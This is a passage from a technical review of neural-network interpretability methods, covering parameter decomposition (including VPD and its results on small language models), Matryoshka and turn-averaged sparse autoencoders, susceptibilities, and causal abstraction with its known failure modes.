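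The remaining objection is that the replacement model may not compute its output the way the original network does. A local replacement model always gives the original output because its error nodes make up any difference, so matching outputs are no evidence that the graph is right. A transcoder can merge steps much as an SAE can merge features. If an MLP responds to blue and to squares with separate neurons, a single "blue square" latent might still predict the MLP's output well, and the graph would show one step where the network has two.

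The usual reply is to intervene on the original network. If inhibiting the "Texas" latents makes that network name another state's capital, the graph's prediction was correct. This is good evidence that the latents carry the right information, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because a latent that merges two features can pass the same test. To detect that a latent merges "blue" and "square", researchers would have to test a blue circle, and they would need some reason to think of it.

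### Units or arrangements

For a circuit to be a unit in its own right, researchers should be able to identify it without first deciding what its nodes are. The Dallas study gives some evidence that they can, because latents in one model and neurons in another led to the same six groups. But Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to expect when they picked 23 of the 257 neurons. Circuits also recur across related tasks. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, the circuit for agreement across a relative clause overlapped heavily with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

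The same overlap makes it hard to say where one circuit ends and another begins. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the ten heads their method ranked highest for indirect object identification, GPT-2 also got worse at other tasks. Since several circuits can also fit the same data, the boundaries seem to depend on the chosen task, the size limit and the type of node.

Circuits, as researchers now define them, are therefore arrangements of smaller parts, and finding a circuit doesn't settle what those parts should be. A circuit still includes the connections between parts, which a list of parts lacks, as the two "green" latents show. These connections come from the network's weights, which exist before anyone trains an SAE or chooses a prompt. Current methods mostly use the weights to link nodes that researchers found by other means, but the weights could also help researchers identify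 the nodes.

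## Pieces of the weights as the unit

Training a neural network changes only its weights, so whatever the network has learned must be in them. Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that activations alone can't reveal which variables a network computes with. Parameter decomposition therefore takes pieces of the weights as the unit of explanation.

A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it replaces and may use another non-linearity, so it can perform calculations that the original layer could not. Parameter decomposition instead keeps the original architecture, so any selection of the pieces adds up to weights that the same network could have had. The same method works for attention and MLP matrices, and a researcher who understands a piece can edit it directly.

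All of this assumes that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. For example, if part of a matrix responds only to directions perpendicular to the current activation vector, that part contributes nothing. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero, the weights that multiply its output have no effect either. When different inputs use different parts of the weights, researchers can use that pattern to find the parts.

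### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in early 2025. It splits a network into components that add up to its weights, and trains them so that a few are enough to reproduce the output on any given input. Each component is a full set of weights, so storing a hundred components takes a hundred times the network's memory. Researchers also have to fix the number of active components in advance, and the method uses gradients to choose which components to activate, although gradients are often poor estimates of importance. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a narrow range of settings.

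Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller. Their unit is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which they call a subcomponent. Multiplying it by an activation vector h gives

(uvᵀ)h = (v·h)u

so the subcomponent reads how far h points along v and writes that amount of u. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, and several of them, perhaps from different matrices, may form a full parameter component.

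A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for computations in superposition. It also means that the matrix alone doesn't determine its subcomponents. Take the 2 × 2 identity matrix I, which returns every vector in the plane unchanged. With e₁ and e₂ for the two axes and a₁, a₂ and a₃ for three arrows 120 degrees apart,

I = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ = ⅔(a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + a₃a₃ᵀ)

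Both sums are exact. We can choose between them by counting the subcomponents each input needs. For the input a₁, the arrow version needs all three, because a₁'s own subcomponent returns only ⅔a₁ and the other two supply the rest. The axis version needs at most two for any input.

The stochastic method treats a subcomponent as causally important for an input to the extent that removing it would change the network's output. Training removes the supposedly unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. The method recovered the right mechanisms in all the toy networks from the earlier work and in two harder ones where the attribution-based method had struggled.

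Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to transformers. They first decomposed a two-layer toy model that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The decomposition recovered the expected two-step circuit, with one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which must carry the identity of one token out of 128. They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and the other Tiger Woods to golf. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions in the first MLP made the model much less likely to name the right sport.

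### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a whole language model in this way, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to account for.

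A separate network, the causal importance function, takes the activations from all layers as input and gives each subcomponent c a number g_c between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A value of 0 means that we should be able to remove the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and a value of 1 means that it has to stay. The network's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times the 28 million weights it helps to decompose.

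The importances set limits on how far training may turn each subcomponent down. Its mask, the number that multiplies it, is

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. If g_c = 1, the mask is always 1. If g_c = 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1, and if g_c = 0.4, any value from 0.4 to 1. The remainder Δ has its own mask and always counts as unimportant. With the masked matrices in place of the originals, the network should give nearly the same output for every choice of the r values.

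Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the r values are random | Unimportant subcomponents are removable in typical combinations |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimiser picks the r values to do the most damage | They are also removable in the worst combinations |
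| Importance minimality | The sum of g_cᵖ over subcomponents and positions | Each input needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency minimality | The same sum, with each g_cᵖ multiplied by log₂(1 + n_c) | No subcomponent combines unrelated mechanisms |
| Size of the remainder | The squared entries of Δ | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

Here n_c is the total of g_cᵖ for subcomponent c over a batch of text. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. Bushnaq and colleagues measure changes in the output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

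Frequency minimality is there because a rank-one matrix can still do several jobs. If one mechanism reads v₁, another reads v₂, and both write u, then

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which is again rank-one. In one theoretical toy network, 64 small circuits share layers of 21 neurons, and subcomponents can merge them in groups of eight. Importance minimality alone gives training no reason to separate them, because one merged subcomponent at a given position costs no more than one specialised subcomponent.

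With the frequency term, the penalty for a subcomponent used at 200 positions is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. Two subcomponents used at 100 positions each have a combined penalty of about 1,332, so splitting the first into two like these lowers the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues added this term after seeing signs that some subcomponents had two unrelated roles, one for positive and one for negative readings along v. They aren't confident it is the best choice, and it doesn't always work. One subcomponent in their final decomposition responds to female names and also to other contexts, many of them apparently scientific.

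### Why every combination must be removable

Suppose two subcomponents add +3 and −3 to some output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only tests removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together could classify both as unimportant. But removing just one shifts the output by 3. VPD has to count both as important because the network uses them, even though their effects cancel.

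Without this rule, a decomposition could even be a lookup table. Each text in the training data would have its own component, which gives the right output for that text and is marked as important only there. One last component, never marked as important, would make the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition would reconstruct every output perfectly with one component per text. The rule excludes it because switching on components that belong to other texts would ruin the output.

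The rule also discourages feature splitting. If a decomposition replaced one broad subcomponent with many narrow ones, training would sometimes switch on several of them together, and their combined output would be too large. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with between half and four times as many subcomponents as in their main run. The number used at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

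If the rule holds, combining the subcomponents needed for one input with those needed for another should still give the right output on both. Explanations of single inputs could then be combined into an explanation of the network.

Random removal is a weak test of the rule. If half of 100 unimportant subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.1, random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3, but removing only the positive ones shifts it by 5. Random sampling would practically never find that combination. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random masks alone, an optimiser could find removals that made the reconstruction worse than random.

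The same example suggests that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, each idle circuit adds a little interference, and most of it cancels out. If an optimiser can choose a different removal for every input, it can keep all the positive interference and discard the negative, which makes every idle circuit look important. The evaluation therefore has to use the same r values for all the texts in a batch, so that only flaws affecting many texts have much effect. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest focusing mainly on the removals that someone might want to make in practice.

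### Results on a four-layer model

The test model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its 24 decomposed matrices could be split into up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 were causally important at each position.

This table compares the prediction loss of the original model with that of the decomposed model without the remainder Δ. The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model needed to reach the same loss.

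| Subcomponents switched on | Validation loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the important subcomponents on, the loss is 2.94, which the original model reached after an eighth of the training that brought it to 2.71. Much of what the model learned later is therefore missing. Other methods may do no better. The only figure Bushnaq and colleagues found to compare with that eighth was 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

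The adversarial test is less encouraging. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents destroys the model's predictions. Some of that may be the harmless interference described above, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a substantially more robust decomposition should be possible.

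They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or total parameters. The comparison gave VPD an advantage, though, because VPD is trained on the network's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to imitate each layer separately.

Training the transcoders on the final output as well eliminated VPD's advantage. The best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, and VPD by 0.3 to 0.4. But the transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained with each transcoder receiving the original model's activations as input. When these received the slightly wrong outputs of earlier transcoders instead, they raised the loss by around 3. Transcoders trained on the imperfect inputs did badly when given the original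 activations. VPD's results hardly changed between the two conditions. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors, which is useful for prediction but isn't what the original MLPs do.

VPD looks weaker on uniqueness. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with different random seeds and, for each vector in one run, found the most similar vector in another. The average similarity was 0.48 for the subcomponents' write vectors and 0.52 for their read vectors, compared with about 0.13 before training. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, although those trained on the final output scored 0.44. For whole VPD subcomponents, the average was 0.28, which has to be lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors.

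These numbers are hard to reconcile with canonical units. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a space of equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. If so, looking for parts in the weights loses one of its main attractions.

### One attention behaviour in several heads

VPD treats the attention matrices of a layer as wholes, without dividing them into heads first, so a subcomponent can extend over several heads. The query matrix multiplies the current token's vector h, and the key matrix multiplies an earlier token's vector g. In terms of their subcomponents, a head's attention score is

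Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_c·h)(u_cᵀ R_τ u_c′)(v_c′·g)

where c runs over the query subcomponents and c′ over the key subcomponents. R_τ is a rotation that depends on τ, the distance between the tokens, and the vectors u are cut down to the entries belonging to that head. The middle factor depends only on the weights. Researchers can therefore work out how strongly two subcomponents interact at each distance before running any text.

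In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent interact strongly at short distances, and weakly or negatively at longer ones. The query subcomponent is important at 97% of positions and the key subcomponent at nearly 100%. One head in that layer looks like a typical "previous token head" because most of its attention goes to the token just before the current one, but the same pair of subcomponents also favors nearby tokens in other heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent barely changed average attention.

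Studying only the previous token head would have revealed only part of the mechanism. The heads also seem to collect mostly different information from the recent tokens, though the evidence for this is weak. One possible reason the behaviour is spread across heads is that a single head can read only a small subspace of the residual stream.

### Small circuits that break

Subcomponents can also be the nodes of an attribution graph. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction.

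They first tested each candidate circuit with everything else switched off, and found a circuit of six subcomponents. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Together, the six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. The circuit looks like a complete and readable explanation.

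The circuit of six subcomponents is incomplete. It promotes "her" but doesn't suppress other parts of the network that promote different words. When an optimiser chose which of the other subcomponents to switch back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A circuit trained to withstand this test had 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150.

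The six-part circuit was still informative. For "The prince lost his crown", the same procedure gave another six-part circuit, and running it on the princess sentence produced "his". This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default unless something overrides that default.

Another prompt shows the problem without relying on worst-case combinations. Given "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with probability 0.547. Removing the relevant attention outputs in the second layer from the original model cut this to 0.015, so they matter to the prediction. But removing the same outputs left the probability at about 1 when everything outside the circuit was switched off. A researcher testing on this stripped-down network would have concluded that they were unnecessary.

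Bushnaq and colleagues believe that this problem affects a large share of published circuits. Most search methods test a circuit against a single background, with everything else removed or replaced at once. If these methods drop the parts that compete with the answer, we would expect some circuits to beat the full network at its own task, as many on the MIB leaderboard do. The concern seems justified, but the extent of the problem is uncertain. The direct evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, and switching weights off isn't the same as replacing activations with values from another prompt. The stricter test could also overstate a circuit's size, for the same reasons that full robustness is too strict.

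### Grouping subcomponents

A mechanism that needs several matrices will appear as several subcomponents, so someone has to put them back together. Earlier work did this by eye in toy networks. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an algorithm that looks for the grouping with the shortest description, measured as

Σᵢ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is used, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name a group, and the other term is the number needed to describe its weights. Merging two groups leaves one to name instead of two, but both sets of weights must then be described even at positions that need only one. The constant α sets how heavily the description of the weights counts relative to the naming. With 10,000 groups and α = 20, for example, two subcomponents used equally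 often should merge if each is used at more than about 75% of the positions where the other is used.

One group found this way combines opening-angle-bracket subcomponents from two attention layers. But Bushnaq and colleagues mostly found single subcomponents readable enough and didn't use the groups. The algorithm also compares importances only at the same position in the text, so it can't connect a query subcomponent at one token with the matching key subcomponent at another, even though the two may be parts of the same mechanism.

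### Editing the weights

If a subcomponent reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should change the network's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write vector with the direction that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked without retraining, but it also changed some other predictions.

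Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. When trained on ten examples, LoRA damaged the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but damaged other text more. With 947 examples, it did less damage to both. They say they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. The edit is good evidence that they understood this subcomponent, but not yet a reason to prefer the method for editing.

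*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) achieved better edits with a version of the method that needs less compute. It decomposes only the mechanisms that a network uses on chosen inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in a large catch-all part, Δ. On ordinary text, Δ is always on. On the chosen inputs, an optimiser may remove Δ to do as much damage as possible, so the subcomponents have to account for the behaviour without it.

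They first applied this to the same four-layer model, targeting CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on English and every other programming language they tried.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's second model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its token embeddings. It had memorised two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 subcomponents, including some specific to one of the two phrases. Removing those stopped the model from completing that phrase and left other predictions almost unchanged. They then swapped the write vectors within two pairs of subcomponents, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as"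 with "np", again with little effect on most other text. The swap is a better test than removal because training had not optimised for it.

The ordinary text was essential. When they decomposed the model using only the two prompts, much as Christensen and Smith had done with their two sentences, the subcomponents reproduced the right answers, but removing them badly disrupted the model's output on other text. Two prompts constrain a subcomponent only along the directions that occur in those prompts, so the rest of it can be arbitrary.

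Even with the catch-all, a narrow target can lead the method to merge two mechanisms in the same matrix if they always act together, with constant strengths, on the chosen inputs. On the four-layer model, the two import prompts gave 77 subcomponents when targeted, but they use 1,708 in the full decomposition.

It can also miss backup mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a token in two separate attention layers, either of which was enough. The decomposition left many of the relevant subcomponents in the catch-all, because it could reproduce the output without them. Vigouroux and Sharkey also found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Someone trying to delete dangerous knowledge from a model would need to find every copy, so this could be a serious weakness. Full VPD also favours the smallest sufficient set, and nobody has fixed the problem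 there either.

### Larger models and mechanisms that are always on

Even 85 million parameters is small by current standards, and the evidence from larger models is discouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model judge four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one from a different subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. The judge was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the VPD subcomponents that seemed most relevant to an SAE latent was also no more precise than removing random ones.

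Cao and colleagues' own method ties each subcomponent to a latent learned at the same time, and trains the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output. It scored between 57% and 68% on the odd-one-out test, and its edits were about three to seven times as precise as random ones. These results don't settle which method is more faithful, because Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirement that unneeded subcomponents be removable in any combination, and their tests mostly measure how readable and precise the parts are. VPD also needs careful tuning for each model, so a better run on Qwen might have scored higher, but nobody has shown that VPD gives readable subcomponents in a model of that size.

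A deeper limit is that parameter decomposition relies on sparse use. It separates mechanisms using inputs that need one and not the other. It can find a mechanism that is always on, as the previous-token pair shows, but the importance terms can't distinguish two mechanisms that are used at exactly the same positions. The identity matrix is the simplest case. The stochastic method described it with two subcomponents that were always active, but any two perpendicular axes would have described it equally well.

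Mechanisms that overlap heavily but not completely should be separable in principle, since separating them lowers the loss, although the optimisation may fail to do so. How much this matters depends on what people want to understand. The method is well suited to rare facts and punctuation rules, but would be much less suited to a general planning process that is active at almost every token.

The subcomponents also describe only the linear steps of the computation. Inside an MLP, their outputs add up before the non-linearity, and the result can't be divided between them. If one subcomponent sends +2 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −3, the neuron outputs 0, although the first alone would have produced 2. The attribution graphs of Bushnaq and colleagues summarise such interactions with gradients, which hold only near one particular input. A short list of the weights in use therefore leaves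 part of the computation unexplained.

Finally, the length of the list depends on how much error one accepts. VPD pushes each importance towards 0 or 1, but removing a subcomponent can do a little damage or a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the single importance value with a cut-off, the level of accuracy at which each subcomponent starts to matter. One decomposition could then give a short, rough description of what the network does on an input, or a longer and more accurate one.

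## Descriptions at several levels

If one decomposition can give either a short, rough account of a network or a long, accurate one, the right amount of detail may depend on the question. A more radical view is that no level of detail is basic. On this view, an explanation should describe the network's behaviour at several levels and how those levels connect, as engineers describe one computer in terms of source code, machine instructions or voltages. It is hard to tell when a coarse description is true of the network rather than just convenient.

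### Five things called scale

Researchers use "scale" for at least five different quantities.

| Scale | One end | Other end | Does the network change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component size | A neuron or rank-one piece of a matrix | A layer | No |
| Text length | One token | A whole conversational turn | No |
| Dictionary size | A few hundred latents | Tens of thousands of latents | No |
| Training time | Random weights | Fully trained weights | Yes |
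| Model size | Millions of parameters | Billions or more | Yes |

Component size, text length, dictionary size, training time and model size can vary independently. For example, a small dictionary has broad latents, but each latent still describes the activations at a single token. The first three change the description of a fixed network, while training time and model size change the network itself, so a trend across those two doesn't show how the levels within one network connect.

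### Coarse and fine latents in one dictionary

As SAEs grow, narrow latents tend to replace or absorb broad ones. Meta-SAEs look for the broad concepts afterwards, by decomposing a finished dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, instead learn coarse and fine latents together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and chose a set M of dictionary sizes. For each size m in M, the first m latents have to reconstruct the activation vector h without help from the rest. The loss is

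Σ_{m∈M} ‖h − (D₁:ₘ z₁:ₘ + b)‖² + αL_aux

where D₁:ₘ and z₁:ₘ are the directions and strengths of the first m latents, b is a learned offset, and L_aux is a standard extra term that helps keep latents in use. The early latents contribute to every reconstruction, so they have to be widely useful. The later ones contribute only to the larger reconstructions and can specialise.

The earlier example shows the effect on absorption. A dog's activation vector is a + d, the sum of the "animal" and "dog" directions. Suppose the smallest dictionary has only an "animal" latent and the next size adds a second latent. If "animal" is active on dogs, the small dictionary reconstructs a and misses d, for an error of 1. If the second latent has absorbed the dogs, "animal" is inactive on them and the small dictionary misses all of a + d, for an error of 2. The larger dictionary can reconstruct the vector perfectly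 in both cases. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss.

The nested loss doesn't quite recover the true directions, though, because the small dictionary does better if its only latent leans slightly towards "dog". If we ignore sparsity, the total error is lowest when the latent leans about 3 degrees if one animal in ten is a dog, and 22.5 degrees if half of them are. The direction of a coarse latent therefore depends partly on how common its subtypes are in the data.

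In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a larger ordinary SAE, a separate latent had absorbed "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue as well as a general one that covered both.

They then trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes on Gemma-2-2B. They compared them with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens. These are the results with an average of 40 active latents per token:

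| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first-letter tasks | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The small loss in reconstruction seems worthwhile given the large drop in absorption, although training took about 50% longer. Matryoshka SAEs also improved or stayed level on almost all measures as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

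This is good evidence that broad and narrow latents can coexist, but the researchers set the levels by choosing the five sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful features across runs or levels of sparsity.

### Features of a whole turn

Ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs work one token at a time, so even a short conversation produces thousands of active latents, many of them about syntax or particular words. In June 2026 Anthropic described turn-averaged SAEs, whose latents each describe a whole turn by the user or the assistant. The method averages the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn, then trains an SAE to reconstruct the average. If k latents are active for each input, a 500-token turn has k active latents to read instead of 500 × k.

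The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The most active per-token latents were about digits and arithmetic. The most active turn-averaged latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what someone auditing the model would want to know.

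Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two kinds of description, and which one did better depended on the task. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with per-token latents, which often name specific words, and 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents.

Averaging also fits poorly with the SAE assumption that each activation vector is a sparse sum of feature directions, because the average includes every feature that was active anywhere in the turn. A feature that is active on one token in 500 contributes only 1/500 of its strength to the average, so the SAE will be biased towards features that persist and may miss a brief but decisive step. These early results also rest on a judge's reading of the descriptions, so they don't show that the model uses turn-level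 features.

### How parts respond to a shift in the data

Researchers can use susceptibilities to connect a component of any size to a pattern in the data without first learning a dictionary. The term comes from physics, where a magnet's susceptibility measures how much its magnetisation changes in a weak field. For a neural network, the equivalent of the field is a small change in the data, such as adding a little more computer code.

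To calculate a susceptibility, researchers let the weights of one component vary randomly around their trained values, with low-loss settings more probable. Let L be the loss on the original data, L′ the loss on the new data, and φ the amount by which a random setting raises L above its trained value. Mixing in a small share h of the new data changes the loss to L + h(L′ − L), which changes how probable each setting is and so changes the average of φ. The slope of that average at h = 0, apart from a constant factor, is

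χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over the random settings. If χ is negative, changes to the component that hurt performance on the original data tend to hurt performance on the new data even more.

Repeating this for many components and many kinds of data gives a table of responses. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a transformer with 3 million parameters. Patterns in the table separated the attention heads that continue repeated sequences from those that handle common short phrases. A susceptibility shows which data a component is sensitive to, but researchers still have to work out what the component computes.

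### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a simple algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network. The algorithm and the network must agree on ordinary inputs and also when researchers intervene on both.

In one task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second does, then compares them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small handmade network in which two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the objects in the first pair. Both neurons are zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they represent B₁.

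An interchange intervention tests this claim with two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the first pair matches in the base and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source, the first pair doesn't match. Copying B₁ from the source into the base makes both variables "different" and changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". If the two neurons represent B₁, patching their activations from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer in the same way.

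In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns the activation vector h into the same number of new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. They apply φ to the base and source activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish its computation. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the algorithm's answer. Distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize this accuracy. In a network trained on the matching task, researchers failed to find B₁ and B₂ in groups of neurons but found them after only rotating the coordinates.

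*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions alone doesn't locate the high-level variables in the network. The map has to specify where they are, so a constructive abstraction assigns each variable its own non-overlapping block of coordinates.

### When every algorithm fits

The test depends heavily on which maps researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map φ is unrestricted, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it performs. They assume that the network solves the task, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers, and that the possible inputs can be listed. They also assume that in every layer, each input produces a different activation vector and each possible output results from some vector.

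The result follows because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. The copied coordinates can identify the source input, and the remaining coordinates can identify the base input. The inverse map can then send each combination to an activation vector that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The agreement is perfect, but the map carries out the whole algorithm.

Experiments showed that training can find such maps even where the theorem doesn't apply. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia models on indirect object identification, using an algorithm with one variable for the order in which the two names appear. Flexible non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps were nearly perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. This makes linear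 maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers said they couldn't formally justify this intuition. Restricting φ to linear maps could also miss variables that a network represents non-linearly.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. They argue that a network may count as implementing many algorithms, and that the good explanations are those that predict its behavior on new inputs. For the matching task, an explanation found with shapes and faces should still work with arrows. This reply has some experimental support, because the non-linear maps for indirect object identification failed when the test names were absent from their training data. The reply doesn't specify how different the new inputs have to be, but it gives researchers a reason to reject a lookup table.

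Restricting the maps doesn't completely solve the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose a network's first coordinate represents the gender of a sentence's subject and its second controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". "The man" produces (−2, −1) and "the woman" produces (2, −1), so both get "is". If we copy only the position along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from the woman to the man, the man's vector changes by (2, 2) and becomes (0, 1). The network now predicts "are", as if it used a rule that women take plural verbs.

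They produced this effect in Pythia-1B, where the false rule was absurd. They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, because the variable was plausible. When adding 27 and 64, a model might represent the carried 1 as a separate variable. If it does, replacing that variable's value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates succeeded.

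Removing those two dimensions barely affected addition accuracy, which fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the dimensions were unused. The geometry gave further evidence, because the direction separating carry from no-carry inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. High interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and researchers should also check whether the network needs the variable and where its ordinary activations lie.

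### When a coarse description predicts itself

Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm, whereas closure starts with a coarse description of a system. The description is closed if it contains everything needed to predict its own future. The simplest example is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A chain with three states, a, b and c, can be described more coarsely by merging a and b into one state, M.

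| Current state | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b, first version | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| b, second version | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, the chance of moving from M to c is 0.2 whether the system is in a or b. The merger works because an observer who sees only M and c can predict the next coarse state as well as one who can tell a from b. The probabilities of moving between a and b don't affect this prediction.

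In the second version, the merger fails because the chance of moving from M to c depends on how long the system has been in M. A system that has just come from c must be in a, so its chance of moving to c next is 0.2. If it stays in M for one step, it is in a with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and in b with probability 0.375. Its chance of moving to c is then 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.275.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, generalise this test. If X is the detailed process and Z is a coarse version of it, Z has informational closure when

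I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another. In other words, the discarded detail would not improve predictions of Z.

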